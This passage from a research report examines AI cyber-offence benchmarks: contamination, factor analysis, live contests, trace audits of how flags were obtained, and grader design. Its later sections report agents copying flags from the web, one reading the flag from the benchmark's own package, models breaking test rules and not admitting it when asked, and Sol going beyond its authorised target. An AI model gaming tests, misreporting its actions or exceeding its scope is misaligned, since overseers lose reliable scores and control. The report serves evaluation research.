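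Averaged over all ten models, completion ranged from 10% on the hardest challenge to 25% on the easiest. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that models do better when a challenge follows a familiar route, from a flaw in a website to full control of the machine, and worse when it involves unusual steps. That may be right, but their challenge types don't predict the scores well. Four challenges have the same two labels, web exploitation and privilege escalation (getting more access than an account should have). The models completed about 24% of one, 23% of another, and 15% of each of the other two. They did slightly worse on those last two than on a challenge the researchers cite as unusual.

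Macaulay and colleagues also found differences within challenge types when they followed human competitions in the 2025–26 season. In the qualifying round of DiceCTF, a hard international contest, AI solved all but one of the binary exploitation challenges. The exception was a difficult problem in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In web exploitation, models handled standard flaws but had trouble with flaws in an application's particular logic and with errors that depend on the exact timing of events. In cryptography, they applied known attacks easily but failed when a challenge needed new mathematics.

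Macaulay and colleagues attribute much of this variation to how much has been written about each type of challenge. Standard memory errors are the most common binary exploitation challenges, so they have the most write-ups. Models were also surprisingly good at attacking web browsers, which people find very hard, and the authors note that there is a lot of public research on browser security. On this account, models' strengths depend on how much practice material is available rather than on how hard people find the challenges.

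Their explanation for cryptography is weaker. They argue that models recombine familiar patterns and can't produce new mathematical reasoning. But OpenAI reports that Astra has since improved two results on the gaps between prime numbers, including a term in one bound that had not changed for more than 80 years. The failures they saw are better understood as limits of the models in use at the time.

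### How to test for a general factor

Psychologists have long asked a similar question about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general factor accounts for this. The same test works for models. It has three steps: correlate the scores on each pair of types across many models, extract the component they share, and look at what is left for each type. In the simplest version,

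score = loading × general ability + remainder

where the loading is how strongly a type depends on the general ability. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out two extreme possibilities. In one, a single ability explains everything that benchmarks have in common. In the other, each benchmark measures its own ability and the abilities are unrelated.

Suppose five models come out six months apart, with these invented scores:

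| Model | Web | Cryptography | Reverse engineering | Score expected from release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 26 | 31 | 30 |
| B | 37 | 48 | 36 | 40 |
| C | 44 | 50 | 56 | 50 |
| D | 57 | 52 | 56 | 60 |
| E | 76 | 74 | 71 | 70 |

The three correlations are all close to 0.9. If every pair of k types has the same correlation r, the strongest shared component accounts for (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k of the variation. With three types and an r of 0.9, that is 2.8 / 3, or about 93%. If the types were uncorrelated, it would be one third.

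The third step can be done roughly by subtracting each model's average from its score in each category. Model B averages about 40, so its 48 in cryptography is about eight points above its average. Model D's 52 is three points below its average. These differences look small, which might suggest that a model's skill in security is almost entirely one general ability.

But scores on each type also rise by ten points per release. Subtracting the score expected from the release date leaves +6, −3, −6, −3 and +6 for web exploitation and −4, +8, 0, −8 and +4 for cryptography. The products of the paired numbers are −24, −24, 0, 24 and 24, which add up to zero, so the correlation disappears. The same happens with the other two pairs of challenge types. A model that is unusually good at cryptography for its date is no more likely than any other to be unusually good at web exploitation.

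The developers in this example could have trained their models on each type separately, adding more practice in all three every six months. That would produce correlations of 0.9 without any far transfer.

Adjusting for release date can also remove the evidence of general skill we were looking for, if that skill is what improved from one release to the next. The adjusted results show whether models from the same period that are better at one type of challenge are also better at another.

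Small samples are another problem. With five models, a correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.99. With two models, as in the Atomic Challenges, any correlation must be exactly 1 or −1, so it is uninformative. Models also aren't independent in the way that people are, because many are trained on the same public write-ups, and several leaderboard entries may be the same model at different settings.

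### What factor analyses have found

Most factor analyses of AI models use general benchmarks and usually find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reported 90%, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks.

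The number of factors is less settled. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one earlier analysis that found three factors in 29 models and another that chose two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that a single capability number predicts benchmark scores well. It also cites an analysis with a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", which reflects strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. This profile is common among Claude models.

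Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted for release date in an analysis of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. The first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6% after the adjustment. The size of this change is very uncertain, with a range from a five-point rise to a 33-point fall.

Zhu also hid the scores on one benchmark and predicted them from the others, first with a single average and then with several factors. The single average explained 77% of the variation in scores on the professional-work benchmarks Zhu was interested in. Using several factors gave slightly better predictions with linear methods, but worse ones with methods based on decision trees. So most of what distinguishes the models is general, though there may be some structure that a single average doesn't capture.

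None of those 12 benchmarks tests security. Spence and colleagues published results for each kind of program, which allow a crude check, though only within reverse engineering. In the runs with limits, seven models have scores for all four of the larger kinds (protocols, file formats, games and malware). Across those models, scores on protocols, file formats and games correlate with one another at 0.93 to 0.98. Malware scores correlate with the other three at 0.74 to 0.82, but these correlations fall to between 0.11 and 0.55 when Sol is excluded.

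The high correlations are real but not very surprising. The seven models range from one that solved nothing to one that solved nearly a third of the versions, and across such a wide range almost any two measures of ability would rise together. Comparing Mythos 5.1 with Astra is a harder test because both models are strong, and how they compare on games differs from how they compare on protocols.

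### Separate skills or unequal practice

One possible explanation for a model's uneven scores is that the challenge types require different skills. Avoiding detection, for example, involves predicting what a defender will notice, which may have little to do with finding a flaw in code. This explanation fits the evasion scores and the evidence from chess and memory training that human expertise transfers poorly.

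Alternatively, models may have one broad skill, and their scores may be uneven because of how much practice they had, the tools they can use, or what they refuse to do. The strong results on browsers fit this reading, as does Opus 5.5's large gain from one extra sentence of instructions. Tools are a less likely explanation for the gaps on SRE-Bench. Vals AI reports that every model had the same toolkit and that nearly all runs used the main analysis tools, whether or not the model did well.

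On balance, the evidence favours a large shared component in models' scores, plus sizeable differences between challenge types. When one upgrade improves reverse engineering, exploit writing and network attacks together, a shared component is very likely, although broader training could also produce that pattern. Because of the differences between types, a model's average over a suite is a poor guide to its score on any type that makes up only a small part of the suite.

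The two readings also lead to different expectations about weak spots. A gap due to practice or instructions can close quickly. Sol solved 13% of the SRE-Bench games, and Astra, which came out about two months later, solved 68%. The evasion score rose by one point between the same two models, so this upgrade didn't fix whatever held it back.

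## Tests on challenges published after training

Astra's gain on SRE-Bench probably doesn't come from memory, because the benchmark's programs are private. A model may have seen the solutions to public challenges in training. Testers can check for this by comparing its scores on those challenges with its scores on ones it hasn't seen.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends, so challenges first published after that date are new to it. Instead of waiting for new challenges, testers can write private ones or rewrite old ones so that a remembered solution no longer works.

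A model may score lower on the new challenges because of contamination, because they are harder, or because the testers scored them differently. An older model can help separate these causes. Suppose a recent model scores 80% on the old challenges and 50% on the new ones, while a model trained before either set existed scores 45% and 35%. The older model can't have seen any of the challenges, so its ten-point drop suggests the new set is harder by about that much. The recent model dropped by 30 points, so perhaps 20 of them come from contamination. This check rarely works for expert-level challenges, because models that old score close to zero on both sets.

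### ExploitBench and its newer version

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome and several other browsers. For each flaw, the model gets a short description, the engine's source code and the patch, and must build a working attack on the unpatched version. According to the research group Epoch AI, all 41 flaws were reported in 2024 or later, though at least one has an official number from 2023. All were public before the benchmark came out in May 2026, so recent models may have been trained on discussions of them.

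A model earns credit for each of 16 steps, grouped into five stages. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the two best models reached each stage in May 2026, counting the best of three attempts.

| Stage | Steps | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the flawed code | 2 | 41 | 41 |
| Make the unpatched version misbehave | 3 | 37 | 27 |
| Gain limited control inside the engine's protective barrier | 4 | 35 | 13 |
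| Get past the barrier | 5 | 21 | 2 |
| Take control and run code of the attacker's choice | 2 | 18 | 1 |

GPT-5.5 completed only the first step of the last stage, and the other seven models never got past the barrier in the standard runs.

Lee and Brumley designed the scoring to make copying difficult. The checking software runs each attack three times and rearranges the engine's memory each time, so an attack that uses memory locations copied from a write-up fails. They found 429 submissions that used fixed memory locations, some of them guessed, and none earned credit. They concluded from the run records that models drew on general techniques they had learned, as a human researcher would, rather than on complete published attacks. They don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

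The models may have had little to memorise for some of the flaws. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that the set includes flaws with no public exploit or bug report. Mythos Preview also exploited one flaw that, according to Lee, human researchers had failed to exploit for more than a year.

Less than four months after the benchmark came out, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried, and that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated the results, so it built a newer version (*Path to Astra*, 2026). That version has 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on these flaws and Sol scored 5.5%.

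OpenAI also reports 11.5% for Sol, which is a better guide to what Sol can do than the 5.5%. The benchmark stops a run after 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool. OpenAI attributes the 5.5% to this limit and says that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

### A remembered flaw

OpenAI gives one example of contamination. On one of the original 41 tasks, Astra received the description and patch for a flaw but couldn't turn it into a working attack. It then recalled a different published flaw in V8, built an attack on that, and succeeded.

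Astra had remembered a different way to attack the program rather than the intended solution, and the benchmark accepted it. This can happen because an old version of a program contains every flaw that people have found in it since, as well as the one the testers chose. A model that remembers any of these flaws may be able to earn full credit. ExploitBench's software checks that the attacker's code ran, but apparently not which flaw made this possible. ExploitGym, which OpenAI also used to compare Astra with Sol, is stricter because a second AI model has to confirm that the attack used the intended flaw.

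Whether such a success should count depends on what the score is for. Knowing about old flaws is part of a security expert's skill, and it would help an attacker whose target hadn't updated its software. It is much less useful against an up-to-date browser, where the known flaws have been patched. The success also doesn't show that Astra could exploit the flaw it was given.

The newer set makes this shortcut harder, because the browser versions are recent and Astra's training data ended before anyone disclosed the 20 flaws. Astra still used two flaws it wasn't given, but nobody had reported them, so it must have found them itself.

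### Why the drop from 100% to 39% is hard to interpret

At least one of Astra's successes on the old set depended on recall, and others probably did too. However, the 61-point drop is a poor estimate of how much recall contributed, because the two tests differ in several ways.

| | Original set | June–August 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 | 20 |
| Target | V8 on its own | V8 and official Chrome releases |
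| Scoring | Best of five attempts, with credit for partial progress | Rate of full success |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits |

The difference in scoring alone could explain much of the drop. On the original set, OpenAI gave full marks for a flaw if at least one of five attempts succeeded completely. The newer scores are probably averages over repeated attempts. They can't be the percentage of flaws solved, which with 20 flaws would always be a multiple of 5%. All three scores are consistent with 200 attempts in total, with 78 successes for Astra and 11 and 23 for Sol's two scores.

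If Astra had a 39% chance of success on every attempt at every flaw, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92% of the flaws (1 − 0.61⁵). If it always succeeded on some flaws and never on the rest, extra attempts wouldn't help and its score would stay at 39%. Under the old scoring, its score on the new flaws would probably be somewhere between 39% and 92%, before adding any credit for partial progress.

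Partial credit matters more for Sol. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 of the 16 steps (34%) on ExploitBench's public leaderboard but reached the top stage on only two of the 41 flaws (5%). Sol's 78.5% therefore doesn't mean it fully exploited 78.5% of the flaws, and comparing it directly with 5.5% greatly exaggerates the drop.

The newer tasks are also likely to be harder. An attack has to work on the official browser as well as on the engine, and Chrome's defences may have improved since the older flaws appeared. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow a complete attack under the test's conditions, so the highest possible score could be well below 100%. Every task in the original set could be solved in some way, because Astra solved them all.

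The 39.0% success rate is more informative than the drop. Astra can't have remembered solutions to flaws that nobody had disclosed when its training data ended, so the result is good evidence of near transfer. The exact rate is uncertain because there were only 20 flaws. Treating them as the only independent observations gives a 95% range of about 21% to 60%, but even 21% would be a substantial success rate against one of the most closely studied programs in the world.

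### Astra's lead over Sol

Many differences between the two sets affect both models, so comparing Astra's lead over Sol on each set avoids some of these problems. If Astra improved on Sol mainly through better recall, its lead should be large on old flaws and close to zero on new ones.

Astra's lead over Sol was larger on the new challenges, at 33.5 points (27.5 using the higher figure for Sol), than on the original set, where it was 21.5 points. But Astra scored 100% on the original set and Sol scored 78.5%, so the lead there could not have been larger, however much better Astra was.

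ExploitGym is a better comparison because neither model came close to the maximum score. It also uses known flaws, but in a wider range of software that includes V8. Astra's odds of success on it were 1.7 times Sol's. On the 20 new flaws, Astra's odds were about 11 times Sol's, or five times using the higher figure for Sol. SRE-Bench, which OpenAI used as a second test that contamination was unlikely to affect, shows a similarly large gain. If Astra had mainly remembered more, we would expect larger gains on the known flaws than on the newer tests, so most of the improvement between the two models is very probably real.

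This doesn't show where the improvement came from. OpenAI might have given Astra much more practice with V8, and Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench so that developers can train models in the same environment they use for testing. Such practice would help a model with new V8 flaws it hadn't seen, but might help much less with other software.

Claude Opus 5's score on the original ExploitBench is weak evidence that a model can do well without specialised practice. OpenAI's comparison lists it at 70%, and Anthropic describes it as a general-purpose model that wasn't specifically trained for cyber tasks. That score could include some recall of old flaws, and the comparison gives no score for Opus 5 on the new ones. Anthropic also says that Opus 5 is better than its predecessor at finding flaws but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. General improvement may therefore be enough for a high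 score on this benchmark, but not for a top one.

### Live competitions

Human hacking contests are a regular source of new challenges. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered AI agents in five online contests in July and August 2025, before anyone had published solutions. To avoid crowding the scoreboard, all the agents shared one team account, and the software passed on only the first correct flag for each challenge to the contest. Each agent saw only its own progress.

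The study combined three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with two scaffolds. Each combination had up to three attempts at each challenge, at about $3 per attempt. On average, the combinations solved 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of 180 reused challenges from contests held between 2017 and 2023.

Lee and colleagues say contamination and difficulty are both possible causes of the gap, and that they can't separate the two. CTFtime, a website that lists contests, gives each one a weight based on participation, results and votes, which is a rough measure of difficulty. The live contests averaged 39.6 and the reused ones 31.6, so the live ones were probably somewhat harder.

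SekaiCTF, one of the hardest contests by this measure, explains little of the gap. Only one of the six combinations appeared in its ranking, which suggests the other five solved nothing. But the published percentages imply 66 successes across 176 live challenges, and leaving out SekaiCTF's 37 challenges would raise the live average only to about 8%.

The gap was also similar for all three models. Their success rates were 2.2 to 2.4 times as high on the reused challenges as on the live ones, and they ranked in the same order on both. A general difference in difficulty would produce this pattern, as would contamination that affected all three models about equally. In either case, the reused challenges were more reliable for ranking the models than for measuring how good they were.

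Lee and colleagues tried to measure contamination more directly by telling two of the models not to use any remembered information about a challenge. The two models' success rate on the reused set fell from 13.6% (49 of 360) to 9.7% (35 of 360). Lee and colleagues attribute much of this drop to contamination, but that is doubtful. A model can't reliably ignore something it has learned, and the instruction not to use "any pre-trained knowledge" might have discouraged the models from using helpful general knowledge too. Some of the difference could also be chance.

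Giving agents web search had a much larger effect. One scaffold's success rate on the reused challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or 62 more solves out of 540. Copying could account for the entire increase, since the logs contained 63 cases in which an agent copied a flag from a website and eight in which it followed a published solution. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from it.

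The agents found the answers during the test, so this isn't contamination, but it does show that many of the answers were online, where developers could have collected them as training data. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which used challenges from the same source, found little sign that agents had memorised the flags. Successful agents usually inspected the target, ran tools and revised their approach before submitting an answer, often using hundreds of thousands of tokens. They wouldn't have needed to do this if they remembered the flag. The paper notes that it can't rule out that agents remembered the method from a write-up, which could lead to the same behaviour.

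The models in *CTFusion* are now old, and a gap between 6% and 14% is weak evidence about models that solve most expert-level challenges. In the 2025–26 contests that Macaulay and colleagues followed, teams with AI solved nearly all the challenges at some events, and those challenges were new at the time. Current models can clearly do well on unpublished challenges of familiar types, but nobody ran a matched set of old challenges at those contests to test whether the models would have done even better on them.

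### Rewriting old challenges

Rewriting an old challenge largely avoids the problem of matching old and new challenges for difficulty. If the rewrite keeps the flaw and its solution but changes everything else, a model that relied on recognising the original text should do worse on the new version.

Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, did this with 16 public challenges written in Python. One is a cipher similar to the museum guard's, except that each letter moves by an amount that depends on its position in the message. The solver has the program that encrypted the message and must work out how to reverse it.

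A tool called Evolve-CTF produced 23 altered versions of every challenge. It renamed parts of the program, sometimes using random strings in several languages. It inserted irrelevant comments, as well as loops, conditions and functions that never affect the result. In the most extreme versions, another tool obfuscated the program by compressing it and encrypting the text inside it. Evolve-CTF then ran the original solution to confirm that it still worked.

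The researchers tested nine models in 13 configurations, with five runs for every version. Each type of change therefore has 1,040 runs behind it.

| Change to the program | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments | 97.0% |
| Useless conditions | 95.1% |
| Useless functions | 94.3% |
| Useless loops | 88.5% |
| Smaller amounts of all four additions | 64.0% |
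| New names and all four additions | 55.7% |
| Obfuscation | 28.4% |

The models did almost as well without the original names in the code, so they weren't relying on familiar words. They did much worse when several changes were combined. Three of the 16 challenges require little more than running the program, and the models solved these almost every time, however much the code had changed. Excluding those three, the success rate on obfuscated programs was only about 12%.

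These drops probably reflect extra work more than a loss of understanding. Running out of the 200,000-token allowance caused 97.9% of failures, while repeated wrong answers caused only 1.1%. On the versions with all four additions, the models used tools about twice as often as on the originals, mostly to search for the relevant code. In one failed run on an obfuscated program, a model quickly worked out that it had to decompress the code but made a syntax error, and after correcting it had too few tokens left to finish. The cap was less than a tenth of AISI's low budget of 2.5 million tokens, so a larger cap might have removed much of the drops.

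The drop is some evidence against the simplest form of contamination, in which a model has memorised the flags. The rewritten programs behave like the originals, so the flags presumably stayed the same, and a model that had memorised them could have submitted them despite the obfuscation.

A remembered method is harder to rule out. A model that had learned from a write-up how to reverse the cipher could still do so after the names changed. Honarvar and colleagues acknowledge that their versions don't test new security skills. They chose challenges that leading models could already solve, so the 98% figure can't be extended to expert-level work. The same changes might affect performance more on harder challenges.

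*PatchBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to defensive work. It first measured how closely AI-written patches resembled the ones that human developers had published for the same flaws. When GPT-5.6 Sol saw only the relevant code, 8.3% of its patches were similar enough for the study to count them as memorised. When it worked as an agent with access to the whole project, 22.0% were. The model has the same memory in both cases, so seeing the project may have helped it recall the published patches, or may only have helped it match the developers' style. To make recall less useful, the researchers moved flaws into different programs and changed the surrounding code. This is a larger change than renaming, because the old patch may no longer fit.

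### New challenges and new types

New challenges don't stay new for long. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) points out that a secret flaw can become public within a week, which turns a test of discovery into an exercise with a known bug. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark deals with this by tying every evaluation to a dated snapshot of the systems and scoring rules. Benchmark authors can also shorten the time their challenges stay new. Lee and Brumley published transcripts of the public models' runs on ExploitBench, which a developer could collect as training data. The 20 flaws in OpenAI's newer set have been public since the summer of 2026, so they won't be a fair test of models with later training cutoffs.

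A new challenge can also be very similar to old ones. OpenAI's newer set covers the same engine and the same kind of work as the original, so a good score on it is evidence only of near transfer. David Brumley, who co-wrote ExploitBench, said of the original results that the same models wouldn't necessarily do as well against a web application (Infosecurity Magazine, *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits*, 2026). The live contests in *CTFusion* covered more types of challenge, but these were the usual types, for which years of write-ups exist.

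A challenge's publication date can show that a model hasn't seen it before, but not how many similar challenges the model practised on. New challenges therefore test far transfer only if their type is also new to the model.

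## Audits of how models obtained the answer

Even when a challenge is new to a model, a correct flag doesn't show how the model got it. Suppose the organisers of the museum puzzle had accidentally left the answer in a file that players could download. A player who opened that file would earn the same points as one who broke the cipher, as would a player who guessed the answer or found it online.

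CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discovered that models had found the flag for a Cybench challenge in one of the challenge's configuration files.

### How a trace audit works

In a trace audit, an auditor examines the record of a model's actions, called a trace, to see how the model obtained the flag. The trace contains every command the model ran and all the output it received. The auditor puts the actions in order, finds where the flag first appears, and checks whether the model had already exploited the target by then.

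Suppose two models list the files on a server, find a mistake in a cipher, run a script that exploits it and submit the flag. In the first run, the flag appears in the script's output, so the exploit produced it. In the second, the flag was already visible in the list of files, so the same actions don't show that the model needed its exploit.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CTF-ABACUS, a tool that automates this kind of audit. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges from four public benchmarks, with a cap of $3 per attempt.

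A text search can find where the flag first appears, but finding the exploit takes judgement because the auditors had no reference solutions to compare with. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each identified the first step in a run, if any, that genuinely exploited the target. Using judges from two companies reduces the risk that a judge favours models from its own family. The two gave similar results, and the figures here come from the Claude judge.

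In 127 cases, the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything the target returned. Human reviewers checked all of them and concluded that the model had worked out the answer in 115, for example by reading a program and doing its arithmetic without running it. In nine others, the model had remembered the flag from training. The remaining three were a leak, a lucky guess and a case the reviewers couldn't settle.

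Security researchers also reviewed 92 of the cases without seeing the AI judges' verdicts. They agreed with 72 of the 77 verdicts that a model had demonstrated an exploit (93.5%) and 13 of the 15 verdicts that it hadn't (86.7%). If the researchers were always right and the same error rates held across all the verdicts, the share of flags with a demonstrated exploit would fall only from 73% to about 70%. But the second agreement rate is based on only 15 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 96%.

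### Where the flags came from

The models recovered 1,056 flags. The paper's percentages and case counts together give this breakdown:

| Route to the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated exploit | 770 | 72.9% |
| Derivation in the model's reasoning, confirmed by people | 115 | 10.9% |
| Direct exposure, with no exploit beforehand | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recall from training or lookup elsewhere | 17 | 1.6% |
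| Leak, guess or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last three rows make up the 16.2% of flags that lacked support. Most were cases of direct exposure, in which the target revealed the flag before the model had exploited anything. Exposure was about nine times as common as recall and lookup combined, so hiding the flags better would remove more unsupported solves than stopping models from remembering or looking up published answers.

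In two of the runs, the model got the flag without accessing the target. DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine, but it called the challenge "well-known" and gave the flag. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target website, so it found the organisers' public solution and copied the flag. In both runs, a fault in the test setup prevented the model from showing the intended skill.

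Milner and colleagues found no reliable way to identify runs with unsupported flags without reading the whole trace. They tried a simple detector based only on the command that first produced the flag. It raised an alarm for 28.2% of the flags that followed an exploit and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it did not distinguish between the two. The same command can be careful analysis in one run and a lucky find in another, depending on what came before it.

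### How stricter scoring changes the results

When Milner and colleagues credited only flags that followed a demonstrated exploit, the six models' scores fell by 17.4% to 22.6%. These figures must be percentage points, because the stricter rule removed 27% of all flags, which would be impossible if every model had lost less than 23% of its own.

This rule is arguably too strict, because it also rejects the 115 flags that models worked out by reasoning. Counting them would reduce the average cut from roughly 20 points to about 12.

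The stricter rule also changed the models' ranking. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With six models, the correlation is 0.60 if, for example, the top model drops to fourth and the bottom two swap places. But the score cuts differed by at most 5.2 points between models, so two models could swap places only if their original scores were within 5.2 points of each other. With about 230 usable runs per model, chance alone can produce gaps of that size.

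The size of the correction depended more on the benchmark than on the model. It averaged 11.4 points on the CTFTiny benchmark and 29.8 on InterCode-CTF, a much wider range than between models. The model explained 0.22% of the variation between runs, less than the 0.36% expected by chance. The benchmark explained 3.69%, about 17 times as much as expected by chance. Both shares are small, so most of the variation was between individual challenges and runs.

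The models didn't always find the same shortcuts. At least one model solved each of 196 challenges. On 46.4% of these, every recovered flag followed a demonstrated exploit. On 13.3% none did, and on the other 40.3% only some did. Only five challenges exposed their flag to all six models. A benchmark effect still makes sense if exposure is the main problem, because a flag exposed by careless design is available to every model. Which models use it varies from run to run.

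InterCode-CTF's large correction may be weak evidence about expert-level tests, because the benchmark's challenges come from picoCTF, a student contest. Cybench's result is more worrying. It had the lowest success rate of the four benchmarks and the largest share of unsupported flags, at 31.0%, so a challenge can be hard to solve as intended and still be easy to bypass. That percentage is uncertain because fewer than one in ten of the flags came from Cybench.

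### Rule-breaking in AISI's tests

CTF-ABACUS didn't cover AISI's private suite, but AISI has examined its own traces for a related problem. In July 2026, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models analysed sometimes broke the rules of AISI's cyber tests. AISI counts a run as cheating if the model takes a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid, without assuming that the model meant to deceive anyone.

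AISI published the rates in a chart, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the numbers. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 14.1% (67 of 475 runs), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%, GPT-5.5 at 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview at 7.8%.

AISI calls these rates lower bounds because the AI monitor it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases. AISI adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on known examples of cheating to estimate how many it missed. When asked, the models didn't reliably admit to what they had done, so their answers would not have revealed all the missed cases. They described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also incomplete. The Decoder reports that Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40%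 of cases.

These rates count attempts, many of which may have failed, so they can't simply be subtracted from a model's score. CAISI's earlier audit suggests that attempts can far outnumber successes. All 14 models in its analysis of flag guessing on Cybench tried to guess at least one flag, but none of the guesses was right. CAISI found only four cases in which a model solved a Cybench challenge with an answer from the internet, three by GPT-5 and one by o3.

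When a model captures a flag by breaking the rules, its score depends on how testers treat that run. Suppose a model captures 70 flags in 100 runs, and 12 of those captures broke the rules. Its score is 70% if testers count the 12 captures, 58% if they mark them as failures, and 66% if they exclude those runs. When METR (2026) tested Sol on software tasks, Sol's result depended heavily on choices like these. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

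AISI says that it reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and that, as far as it knows, none of those results includes a successful cheat. Cheating has therefore probably not inflated its expert-tier scores much. Reviewers could have missed some cases, but undetected cheating would have to be very common to explain the rise in those scores from zero to about 70%.

Unlike the corrections in CTF-ABACUS, rule-breaking seems to depend on the model. All five rates are consistent with 475 runs per model, and with that many runs, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is unlikely to be due to chance. More capable models did not break the rules more often. An exposed flag is mostly the designers' mistake, but rule-breaking is the model's own behavior, which AISI thinks depends heavily on training.

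OpenAI's results also suggest that training matters. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond their authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and the more capable Astra never did. Astra might behave differently in other tests, but greater skill doesn't have to bring more rule-breaking.

### Checking for the intended flaw in ExploitGym

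Benchmark designers can build a check into the grading instead of auditing the scores afterwards. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of known software flaws by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, uses an AI judge to read the trace behind each captured flag and confirm that the attack used the intended flaw.

The check removed a large share of the successes. These are the results for five of the seven models in the study, with two hours per task and standard software defences turned off:

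| Model | Flags captured | Captured through the intended flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |

Mythos Preview was only slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym when only flags were counted, but its lead grew from 16 tasks to 37 after the check on how the models obtained them. The correction varied a lot between models, unlike in CTF-ABACUS. ExploitGym's targets, like ExploitBench's, often contain flaws besides the one the model is given, and models differ in how readily they look for them.

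Wang and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of human experts on 58 successful runs. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In the other two, the Claude judge wrongly credited a model with using the intended flaw when the model had used another.

That matters for the comparison in the table, because only the Claude judge assessed Mythos Preview's runs. The experts found 28 runs that had used a different flaw, and the Claude judge missed two of them. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrongly counted, far too few to remove its lead.

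### Fixing SEC-Bench Pro's grader

SEC-Bench Pro gives the model the source code of a browser engine or the Linux kernel and the type of flaw to look for. The model has to write an input that makes the program fail in the expected way. There is no flag to check, so the grader has to decide whether the failure came from the intended flaw.

The simplest rule accepts any crash, including crashes caused by other flaws. A stricter rule accepts an input only if it crashes the original program and runs cleanly on the patched one. This can reject valid solutions, because the same input may trigger a neighbouring flaw that remains in the patched program or make that program stop with a harmless error.

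Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-bench Pro*, compared both rules with an AI judge that sees what the input does to the original program, the patched one and the latest version. On the Linux tasks, GPT-5.5 had 106 valid solutions:

| Grading rule | Solutions credited | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 116 | 10 | 0 |
| Crash before the patch, clean run after it | 52 | 2 | 56 |
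| AI judge comparing three versions | 102 | 3 | 7 |

A seemingly reasonable rule could therefore halve a model's score. The stricter rule also lowered the best models' scores most, because they had more valid solutions to lose. Accepting any crash instead inflated scores, especially those of weaker models. On the V8 tasks, it raised GPT-5.5's total from 49 to 58 but Claude Opus 4.6's from 23 to 42. Across all models and targets, the AI judge credited 97.2% of the valid solutions, and 99.1% of the solutions it credited were valid.

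OpenAI used the benchmark's public grader for GPT-5.6 Sol but later found that it couldn't identify the causes of failures accurately enough. OpenAI says this created an "error ceiling", presumably because the grader rejected some valid solutions. OpenAI added a second AI agent that reads the model's trace and tests whether repairing the relevant source files stops the input from working. If the input still works, it must depend on something other than the code that was repaired. OpenAI also reported the fix to the benchmark's maintainers.

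OpenAI's need for this fix is a little surprising, because the mistakes Lee and colleagues found in their judge were all on Linux tasks, and OpenAI's version of the benchmark contained only browser engines. OpenAI may have used an earlier version of the grader, or its newer models may have produced solutions unlike those the researchers had checked. If the second explanation is right, testers will need to recheck their graders as models improve.

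### Unintended solutions and remembered methods

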